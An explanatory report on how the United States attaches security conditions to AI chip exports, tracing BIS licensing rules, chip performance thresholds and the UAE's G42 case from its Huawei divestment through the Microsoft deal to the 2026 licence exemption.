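# Whether countries outside China accept security conditions on imported US AI chips

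## How the United States attaches security conditions to AI chip sales

AI chips are the advanced processors that companies use to train and run AI models. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading ones. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted their export to keep them from China's military and from the Chinese companies that build the most capable models. A chip sold to another country can still end up serving China. A dealer can illegally resell it in China, which officials call diversion, or a Chinese company can rent time on it over a network, which they call remote access.

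The United States has sold AI chips to many countries on security conditions. The buyer guards the chips, checks its own customers, reports on how they use the hardware and in some cases lets inspectors in. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and several of Malaysia's neighbours have all faced such terms, or proposals for them, since 2024. Judging whether these countries accept the supervision, bargain to get rid of it or look for chips elsewhere requires evidence of their conduct as well as the paperwork.

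### Why American rules apply to a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. An Emirati company that legally bought Nvidia servers in 2024 could therefore still have needed US permission to sell them to another company in Abu Dhabi.

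Nvidia relies mostly on factories in Taiwan to make its chips, and the United States controls these foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers an item made abroad when it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant that depends on them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the version for advanced computing still applies to every destination. The firm adds that the newest control, on data centres that serve Chinese companies, applies even to foreign goods with only a small share of American content, which are normally exempt from US rules. The control also covers later changes of use, even when the chip's current holder had no part in the original sale.

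BIS's legal authority extends to foreign buyers, but it has no police powers abroad, so its leverage comes mostly from being able to withhold future shipments. That leverage is real in the Gulf because the region's computing plans are so large. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued in November 2025, allowed G42 and Humain, the state-linked AI companies of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Two months later, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, noted that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 such chips. On those figures, each company had permission to buy about 7% of the chips needed for one gigawatt and would need further approvals for the rest.

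These conditions work only while no seller outside the United States offers chips as good. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the United States as "the global leader in advanced computing" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but a press release from the agency that runs the controls is weak evidence about the market. Companies had worried about foreign competition for years. In comments on the first controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap American sellers left. Other commenters feared that the burden on re-exporters would push manufacturers to design products without American parts. In the document that extended the controls to the Gulf, BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage.

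### From application to penalty

An export licence is the US government's permission for a particular export. The exporter, rather than the foreign government, normally applies for it, and may be a chipmaker, a server company or a cloud provider. The application names the goods, the recipient and the end users. For AI chips, the applicant also had to state the total computing power of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile in August 2026.

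BIS then reviews the application with other departments. Its rules determine whether officials start by presuming approval, presuming denial, or judging the case on its merits. Under the October 2023 rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials were to presume approval for countries outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places, in which case they were to presume denial. On paper, an Emirati or Saudi buyer could therefore expect approval, though the terms and timing were still open.

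The United States sets security terms for AI chip sales as conditions on the export licence. The exporter is legally responsible for meeting these conditions and passes on any obligations that fall on the buyer. The US government then monitors compliance partly through company reports and partly through its own officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, and American officials carry out end-use checks, which are visits to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

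A buyer that fails such a check risks being added to the Entity List, the US register of foreign companies and other bodies that officials judge to be acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send listed companies goods that would not otherwise require one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often presumes that it will refuse one. According to BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023), a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

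The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes 46 additions to the Entity List, including five companies in India, two in Malaysia and one in Singapore. BIS's reasons mostly concerned supplies to Russia and to blacklisted Chinese firms, so this is not an AI chip case. But one reason was evasive or misleading behaviour during end-use checks, which means obstructing an inspection can be enough to get a company listed.

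The 2018 act also provides for fines and prison terms. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

### Which countries have needed a licence

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains the most favoured countries, and A:6 contains other relatively trusted partners. Countries in D:1 raise national security concerns, those in D:4 raise missile technology concerns, and those in D:5, including China, are under a US arms embargo. The United States used these existing groups when it extended its chip export controls to the Gulf in 2023.

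| Date | Who needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, with Macau added in January 2023 |
| November 2023 | All of D:1, D:4 and D:5 except countries also in A:5 or A:6; also companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate |
| January 2025 | The whole world on paper, under the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | In practice the November 2023 list again, after BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement |
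| July 2026 | The same, with an exemption for approved buyers in the UAE |
| November 2026 | The same, plus Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies whose suppliers report the sales |

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists 22 countries that the 2023 rule covered in addition to those under arms embargoes. They include all six Gulf monarchies, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Vietnam. India, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia are not on the list.

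BIS gave diversion to China as its reason for the extension, but it used country lists drawn up for other purposes. Sellers needed a licence to send Nvidia's best chips to the UAE because the country was in D:4, the missile group. The UAE was also in D:3, the chemical and biological weapons group, but that listing played no part in the chip rule. Malaysia was not in D:4, so for three years its buyers could import the same chips without a licence unless they belonged to a Chinese group. Gulf companies have therefore dealt with licence conditions since 2023, while Malaysia's conduct before November 2026 is evidence of how it treated diversion but little evidence of how it responds to conditions in a US licence.

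The part of the 2023 rule that covers Chinese-owned companies outside China has remained in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), responding to exporters' questions, confirms that it still applied after the 2025 decision on the worldwide requirement. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence throughout.

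### How the rules measure a chip

The licence requirement depends on how powerful a chip is, and BIS measures that with a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and it makes up most of the computation in AI models. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

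Take the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. On its product page Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the most powerful version, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters. In the chip's datasheet Nvidia notes that the starred figures assume sparsity, a technique that saves work by skipping zeros, and that they halve without it. BIS counts only the dense figure, without the shortcut, which is 1,979. Nvidia's number already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it stands in for the "2 × MacTOPS" part of the formula:

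1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, and the answer comes out the same. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip enters the most tightly controlled class. (A chip rated at 1,600 or more also enters it if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon.)

Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Whether a chip meets that limit can depend on whether its TPP is calculated from dense or sparse figures. The H100 meets it on the dense figure but would not on the sparse one, which gives 31,664. The November 2026 control on data centres serving Chinese companies applies above a combined TPP of 12 million. On the dense figure, that is about 758 H100s, far fewer than the 35,000 newer chips that G42 and Humain were each allowed to buy.

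### What the conditions ask for

The fullest published set of conditions applies to sales to China itself. It appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule with the 21,000 limit. The applicant must describe the physical security at the site that will receive the chips. The buyer must screen its customers and restrict what they can do with rented computing power, to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users based in, or with owners in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. BIS reserved the right to check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

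Nothing comparable is public for the Gulf. The Commerce Department made its approval of the G42 and Humain purchases conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not list. Soliman called this a vague mandate and urged the department to publish the terms so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what they were investing under. But when a commenter in 2023 asked for statistics, including how many licences carried restrictive conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the law obliges it to withhold licensing information unless officials decide that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask to see this information, but everyone else depends on official summaries, company statements and leaks. Not finding a document that requires Humain to admit inspectors is therefore only weak evidence that it is not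 required to.

Some conditions let American officials monitor the buyer through information they can check: usage reports, lists of remote customers, laboratory tests and site visits. Others only commit the buyer to behave in a certain way. For example, a promise to keep the server hall locked is only a commitment unless someone inspects the site. Officials must also rely on the operator's word for a ban on Chinese users, unless the operator has to provide a customer list they can check.

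Limits on Chinese equipment are also usually commitments. G42's commitment to remove Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, became known through interviews and press reports and does not appear in any published licence.

Assurances between governments are general commitments. The United States and the UAE agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. BIS later eased the rules for the UAE in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, crediting the country with a "commitment to implementing effective export controls". The UAE may well deserve that credit, but the US government cannot use such a commitment to determine where particular servers are.

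Investment in the United States is the condition least related to security. BIS cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment among its reasons for the July 2026 change, and press accounts from 2025 tied Emirati chip approvals to matching investment. Outsiders can track this investment fairly easily, but a buyer could invest everything it promised and still let chips reach China, so investment is better understood as part of the price of the chips than as a safeguard.

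### Telling acceptance from a promise

Judging any of these countries requires knowing what Washington demanded, what the buyer promised, what the buyer then did, and what else it could have bought. A company that submits to inspection when no other seller has a comparable chip mainly shows that it wants the chips. Its decision says more about its attitude to inspection if it could have bought usable Chinese chips instead.

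By this standard, a buyer accepts security conditions if it takes on duties that give American officials real information and keeps performing them even when doing so is to its disadvantage. Opening its records counts, as does turning away a Chinese tenant who would have paid well. Commitments that nobody can check count for less, however broadly they are worded.

Showing that a buyer bargained away a security condition requires evidence that the United States proposed the condition, that the buyer tried to change it, and that the chips were then supplied on lighter terms. A relaxed rule alone is not enough, because Washington also changes its rules for its own reasons or under pressure from many sides at once. According to Morrison Foerster, it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, so that change can't be credited to any single buyer.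 The exemption for named Emirati buyers is harder to interpret. It could be a reward for good conduct, the result of hard bargaining, or both.

Hedging means keeping or building access to another supplier while still buying from the United States, so a country that stopped buying American chips altogether would be changing suppliers rather than hedging. A working data centre full of Huawei chips is good evidence of hedging, and so is a signed and paid-for order. A minister's remark about keeping options open is not good evidence, because it commits the country to nothing and may be aimed at negotiators in Washington. A company may also buy Chinese chips because they are cheap or because Nvidia has a waiting list. Outsiders can distinguish these motives from insurance against American conditions only by the timing of the purchase or by what the buyers say.

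A signed promise is weak evidence that a country accepts US security conditions. Buyers sign before the chips arrive, when they have strong reason to agree, and a company that planned to cheat would sign as readily as one that planned to comply. The signer is often a single company, whose promise doesn't bind its competitors or its government. Some conditions are also withdrawn before anyone has to comply, as the worldwide ones were in 2025. A lack of diversion reports after signing proves little, because there would be none if the buyer were honest or if nobody inspected it. Better evidence would be that the buyer filed reports, admitted inspectors or refused customers, but for the Gulf licences most of that evidence is in files that BIS may not make public.

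## The UAE from 2024 to 2025: G42 accepts conditions to get chips

More is known about G42's dealings with Washington than about those of most foreign chip buyers, largely because so many people there distrusted the company. G42 builds data centres, trains AI models and runs a large health business. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a promise from G42 carries more official weight than one from an ordinary company.

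### The break with Huawei

G42 used to buy servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. In 2023, G42 held private talks with BIS. According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), it agreed to pare back its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. That November, the same month the US licence requirement reached the UAE, G42 gave up its stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a senior G42 representative later said the company did this "willingly". The company may have seen it that way, but it agreed under threat of penalties, so the sale is weak evidence of goodwill.

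In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides." Fortune (2023) reported that G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei. Albergotti (2024) reported in Semafor that G42 then also removed equipment it already owned, taking every part with ties to China out of its older data centres, even parts that were unplugged.

The best-known figure for the cost comes from a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation that sent a delegation to the UAE in October 2024 to interview officials and executives. A G42 representative told the delegation that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. CSIS did not audit that number, and the UAE government paid for some of the delegation's travel, though it had no say in the text. The loss was probably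 smaller than $2 billion, because one G42 representative also admitted that a good part of the equipment had already lost much of its value. The report is still better evidence than Xiao's interview, because officials at Microsoft, an American company with its own licences at stake, said their staff had watched G42 remove and discard Huawei equipment.

### What the Microsoft agreement required

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The White House liked the investment because it displaced Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024).

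The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between G42 and Microsoft. Both governments were closely consulted on it, and each company gives assurances to its home government. The United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology when the deal was struck, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carried a Reuters interview with Smith.

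Microsoft executives described G42's main duties in the same article. G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology ("know your customer") and must not let Chinese firms train AI models on it. It must also comply with US regulations as they change. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would then not have to go through the Emirati courts, and it could seize G42's assets in many countries.

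CSIS, citing Semafor, reports that the deal also bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft's G42 AI Deal 'Positive' As It Ousted Huawei*, citing the *New York Times*, lists the removal of Chinese equipment as another requirement.

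Smith expected Microsoft to restrict sensitive technology in the deal's first phase. In the second, it might export model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. One protection under consideration was a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside the data centre with tighter control of physical access to the chips and weights. Smith gave no firm date for the second phase and called the provisions for the Commerce Secretary's approval "informal".

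Microsoft is therefore the day-to-day enforcer. It has a strong reason to enforce the conditions properly, since it would answer to BIS if chips from its own facility served a Chinese company. It also owns part of G42 and makes money when customers fill the data centres. The companies haven't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how large the penalties are or what would trigger them.

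### Why officials doubted the break with China

Congress and the Pentagon were less enthusiastic than the White House. In January 2024, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already asked the Commerce Department to consider trade curbs on G42, alleging that the company had active relationships with blacklisted firms including Huawei. G42 categorically denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex", the news site Space War reported.

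Despite the denial, the chairmen of two House committees wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in July that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were working to evade American sanctions and export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They noted that the UAE's president had just been in Beijing discussing cooperation on AI. They wanted an intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese state before any technology was transferred, and much stronger safeguards in the second phase of Microsoft's deal with G42. They were not trying to stop the deal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) describes it as potentially "very positive for America", provided that Congress and the executive branch vet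 it.

Some Pentagon officials worried that G42 would never cut its Chinese ties completely, according to Quartz, citing Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed sources. Public information gave them good reason to worry. G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees Lunate, and according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), his private investment firm is also G42's parent company, so he kept influence over the shares. CSIS called this more of a reorganisation than a true divestment, which seems right. A passive stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to a server hall in Abu Dhabi, so the transfer is not evidence of diversion, but it does show that the Emirati side was prepared to interpret a promise very narrowly.

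The state-owned telecoms company e& is a more practical concern. In February 2024, two months before the Microsoft deal, it signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. CSIS found that e& had owned 40% of Khazna since 2021, with G42 holding the other 60%. Khazna builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. G42 could therefore remove Huawei equipment from its own buildings while its partner in Khazna kept Huawei as a supplier.

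Classified information may have added to the distrust. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye relayed the report, and FDD (2025), a Washington research organisation, identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. The allegation rests on unnamed sources. It concerns G42's conduct before its break with China, so even if true, it doesn't show that the company broke its 2023 promises. But it would explain why officials who had seen the intelligence wanted more than promises.

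CSIS also speculates that China's failure to complain about the scrapped hardware might point to a quiet understanding with the UAE. But Beijing may have decided that a few old servers weren't worth a quarrel with a country with which it did $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023.

Emirati officials never offered to break with China beyond AI. Several told CSIS that they were decoupling from China in AI, and one said this had to happen in "that isolated part of our economy". Another called complete decoupling "anathema". The UAE and Chinese air forces exercised together in Xinjiang in July 2024, the same month the House chairmen sent their letter.

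### The first licences

Albergotti reported in September 2024 that the United States had nonetheless agreed earlier that year to let G42 buy advanced Nvidia chips, including a sizable order of H100s. Axios later reported that the United States had approved a separate licence that September for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE.

According to Axios's sources, that licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from D:5 countries (the arms-embargoed group that includes China) and anyone on the Entity List. The ban covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. The licence also barred training models there for people from D:5 countries. G42's own obligations came through its contract with Microsoft.

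These quantities were small compared with what G42 wanted. Executives told CSIS that Khazna and G42 were building three data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100, with room for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times more capacity than the Microsoft agreement covered, with other partners if necessary. Nearly all of it would need American permission, so G42 had a strong incentive to follow the rules in its first data centres.

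### The May 2025 framework

The planned scale grew in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the US and UAE governments agreed a framework. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes it in general terms. The framework provides for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre within a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, "meeting robust US security standards". In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) named G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the companies involved and gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026.

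The chip numbers come from unnamed sources. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported, while talks were still going on, that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. Over the life of the deal, G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times its allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule. *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, said American officials had at one point planned to approve around 100,000 chips a year for the whole UAE, which is about what G42 alone would get under the proposed deal.

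In return, the UAE promised to match the chip shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. It had already pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, without breaking the sum down by project.

The accord greatly increased the number of chips on offer, but some American officials complained that it lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions for a region with close ties to Beijing. Hawkins and her colleagues reported in May that it was unclear whether Washington would even forbid the use of the new data centres to train Chinese AI models, as the Microsoft licence of September 2024 had done. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead.

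The administration answered that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips, in the words of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. This offers some protection, because Microsoft and Oracle have headquarters, executives and other licences within reach of American courts, and G42 mostly doesn't. But an American operator can also unknowingly rent computing power to a front for a Chinese company, so the arrangement still depends on customer checks. The administration's answer also didn't address the fifth of the chips that G42 would own.

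The joint supervision also started late. Under the framework, the governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The group first met on 26 March 2026, ten months later, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

### Licences for American companies, then for G42

The US licensed no chips under the framework for nearly five months, and some Emirati officials grew frustrated. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives travelled to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to press their case with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others.

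BIS finally issued licences in the autumn, but none for chip sales to G42. The news broke in October. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the licences covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers with projects in the UAE, including Oracle.

The timing of approvals seems to have depended more on investment than on security. A US official said the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans for reciprocal investment, and The Star's sources expected later licences to depend partly on how those plans unfolded. G42 responded by advertising its security. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), a spokesperson said its systems were built to "meet and exceed license conditions". Semafor also noted that G42's protocols already met industry standards, so it had few upgrades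 left to offer. Further upgrades would not have helped if officials were waiting for investment. But distrust of G42 could also have kept it out of the October batch, and one analyst blamed "bandwidth issues" in the administration.

In November, Microsoft disclosed its own UAE licence. One of its executives called it a "first step" towards licences for other large American firms and possibly for G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). Within days, G42 received approval for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents, subject to the unpublished "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Saudi Arabia's Humain received a matching approval. The Commerce Department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance continuously. This wording suggests that officials were still working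 out the terms when they announced the sale, though it could also refer to routine contact about existing rules.

The approval covered 35,000 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 had been expecting and less than an eighth of the 300,000 expected from 2025 to 2027. At the Middle East Institute's rate of chips per megawatt, they would fill about 70 megawatts of the campus, which was due to have 200 megawatts running in 2026. American operators with their own licences could fill some of the remainder. Approving the chips in stages also let BIS keep leverage over G42 that it would have lost with a single large approval.

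Xiao's response was mostly about money. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* quotes him as saying, "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US."

The chips took another half-year to arrive. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* records that Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that the first chips had been delivered, with more on the way. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* dates the arrival to the same month and identifies it as the first batch under the 2025 agreement. These weren't the first advanced Nvidia chips in the country, since G42 had started installing H100s in 2024. Neither account makes clear how many chips came or whether they went to G42 or to an American operator.

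### What G42's compliance system checks

G42 calls its system the Regulated Technology Environment. When G42 announced the November licence, it said the system would govern the new chips and had been approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Most of what is known about what the system contains comes from G42 documents that CSIS saw in 2024, Semafor's reporting and later company announcements.

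According to Semafor, G42's newer data centres contain hardware made only by Western nations. The computing equipment is physically separate from cameras, cooling and all other equipment, so that an attacker can't reach the servers through a badly secured air conditioner. G42 screens workers, customers and visitors, and doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work there.

G42 says it also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The documents also include stricter checks on customers who train the most advanced models. Sensors record what happens inside the facilities, and G42 watches for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

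Under these measures, removing a rack of chips would probably set off several alarms. But if a Chinese company rented a modest amount of computing power through a respectable-looking firm in a third country, its usage would look like any other customer's on the load monitors, and only good customer checks would expose it.

CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found G42's description plausible, though they could not fully verify it, and the controls consistent with normal American commercial practice. They doubted that commercial practice is enough, because it is designed to protect privacy and stop criminals rather than to resist a determined state. This concern applies equally to data centres in Virginia and Abu Dhabi.

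The documents list "conformity inspections", record keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to notify BIS of any non-compliance as export licence requirements. The licences G42 had by 2024 therefore involved some kind of inspection, although the CSIS summary doesn't specify who carries out the inspections or how often. G42 also hired US Defense Department contractors to test its defences by attacking them. That is a serious test, but G42 was the client and the results are not public. Microsoft has its contractual powers in the facilities it runs. The public record doesn't show whether American officials may visit unannounced.

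In February 2026, G42 announced its intent to build a more ambitious system, a "common operating picture" of its American chips. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes a system that would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, use cryptographic methods to track how much computing each cluster does, and give regulators a standing channel to the company. (Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries working on AI and chip supply chains, which the UAE joined in January 2026.) Continuous monitoring would replace periodic audits. How useful this would be depends on whether American officials could see the data directly.

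Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. He also called it a voluntary pilot, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. In April, the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

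This appears to conflict with G42's November 2025 press release, which presented the licence as building on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration", though the phrase may have meant only a shared understanding between governments at the time. The strongest proof against diversion that G42 has offered was still a plan in the spring of 2026, months after the licence and weeks before the ambassador confirmed that chips had arrived.

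### A selling point or the only option

G42 may have embraced monitoring because it was good for business. The company claims to have adopted stricter controls than Washington or Microsoft required, and it offers its planned tracking system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. Security was its main argument when it had to persuade the Commerce Department in October 2025.

Compliance also seems to have raised G42's costs and lost it customers. A G42 executive told CSIS that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and said the company was losing customers to less restricted competitors. Complying despite those losses is closer to real acceptance than signing a pledge. The only evidence for them is the executive's word, though, and he had an interest in saying it. He also asked the United States to standardise the requirements and apply them to companies around the world,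 which would have put his competitors under the same burden.

G42 may instead have complied because nobody else could sell it what it needed. The best evidence is that Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that American technological leadership was the key reason they were willing to decouple from China in AI. China could not make nearly as many advanced chips as G42 wanted, and Huawei's reported offer in 2025 was for a few thousand older ones.

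G42 looked for suppliers besides Nvidia. It became the largest customer of Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker, and worked with AMD and Qualcomm. By October 2024, it had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home, according to Semafor's *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (2024). But these companies are all American, and a buyer that uses a data centre in Texas is about as dependent on the US government as a buyer can be. G42 was insuring itself against Nvidia's waiting list and slow export licences, rather than hedging against dependence on the United States.

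The second reading explains more. It accounts for why G42 gave up its Chinese holdings only after BIS had threatened it and as the licence requirement came in. It also accounts for why the government waited for US terms, which it would not have done if it had wanted separation from China for its own sake. One official told CSIS that the UAE was hesitant to decouple further from China until Washington spelled out what it would take to move up the list of country groups.

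G42 also volunteered for tracking that its licence apparently didn't require, which lack of choice doesn't explain. By then it had approval for 35,000 chips and wanted hundreds of thousands, and transparency was one of the few things it could still offer. It had also built much of the system for its own reasons. Semafor traces G42's secure data centres to Emirati worries about the 2018 US CLOUD Act, which can require American technology companies to hand over customer data held abroad. G42 and Microsoft designed their joint cloud so that a foreign government using such a law could obtain the data but not read it.

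That limits what the monitoring can show. G42 can let American officials see where a chip is, who is renting it and how heavily it is used, while the content stays encrypted. This information may be enough to catch diversion. The arrangement also matches the position Emirati officials took at the March 2026 meeting, where they offered closer alignment with American technology and standards but insisted on preserving the UAE's sovereign decisions.

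While G42 needed a licence for every shipment, it had reason to accept security conditions both as a selling point and because it needed the chips. These motives could lead to different behaviour only once G42 could get chips without first satisfying a licensing officer, as it has been able to do since July 2026.

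## The UAE in 2026: licences dropped for named buyers

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into A:5, its most favoured group of countries, and dropped the licence requirement for AI chips going to a list of named buyers there, including G42. Most Emirati companies aren't on that list and still need a licence for the chips. G42's place on the list expires in April 2027.

### Who can buy without a licence

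Chip exports to the UAE required a licence because the country was in group D:4. Moving it to A:5 would normally have lifted that requirement for almost every buyer in the country at once, so BIS named the UAE in the chip controls to keep the requirement in place. It then exempted sales in which the final recipient and all the end users are on a new approved-entity list, which the Federal Register published with the rule.

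| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under a standing permission | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
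| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | No, but they may apply to join the list | No, but they may apply | Not applicable |

The standing permission, called Strategic Trade Authorization, lets sellers ship goods such as thermal cameras, some satellites and some military items without an individual licence. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, the parties must still meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions. Those conditions don't apply to AI chips for listed buyers, because such sales need neither a licence nor the standing permission.

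BIS also set no public limit on quantity, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) noted. Eight months earlier, BIS had capped G42 at 35,000 chips. Despite the article's title, the US had required a licence for these exports, not banned them.

But the exemption doesn't let G42 pass its servers to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. BIS approved all subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but for G42 it named only G42 Cloud Technology and, in a separate entry, Core42. Khazna, which builds G42's data centres, isn't on the list. That may not matter if Khazna only houses equipment that G42 uses, but a careful exporter would ask BIS first.

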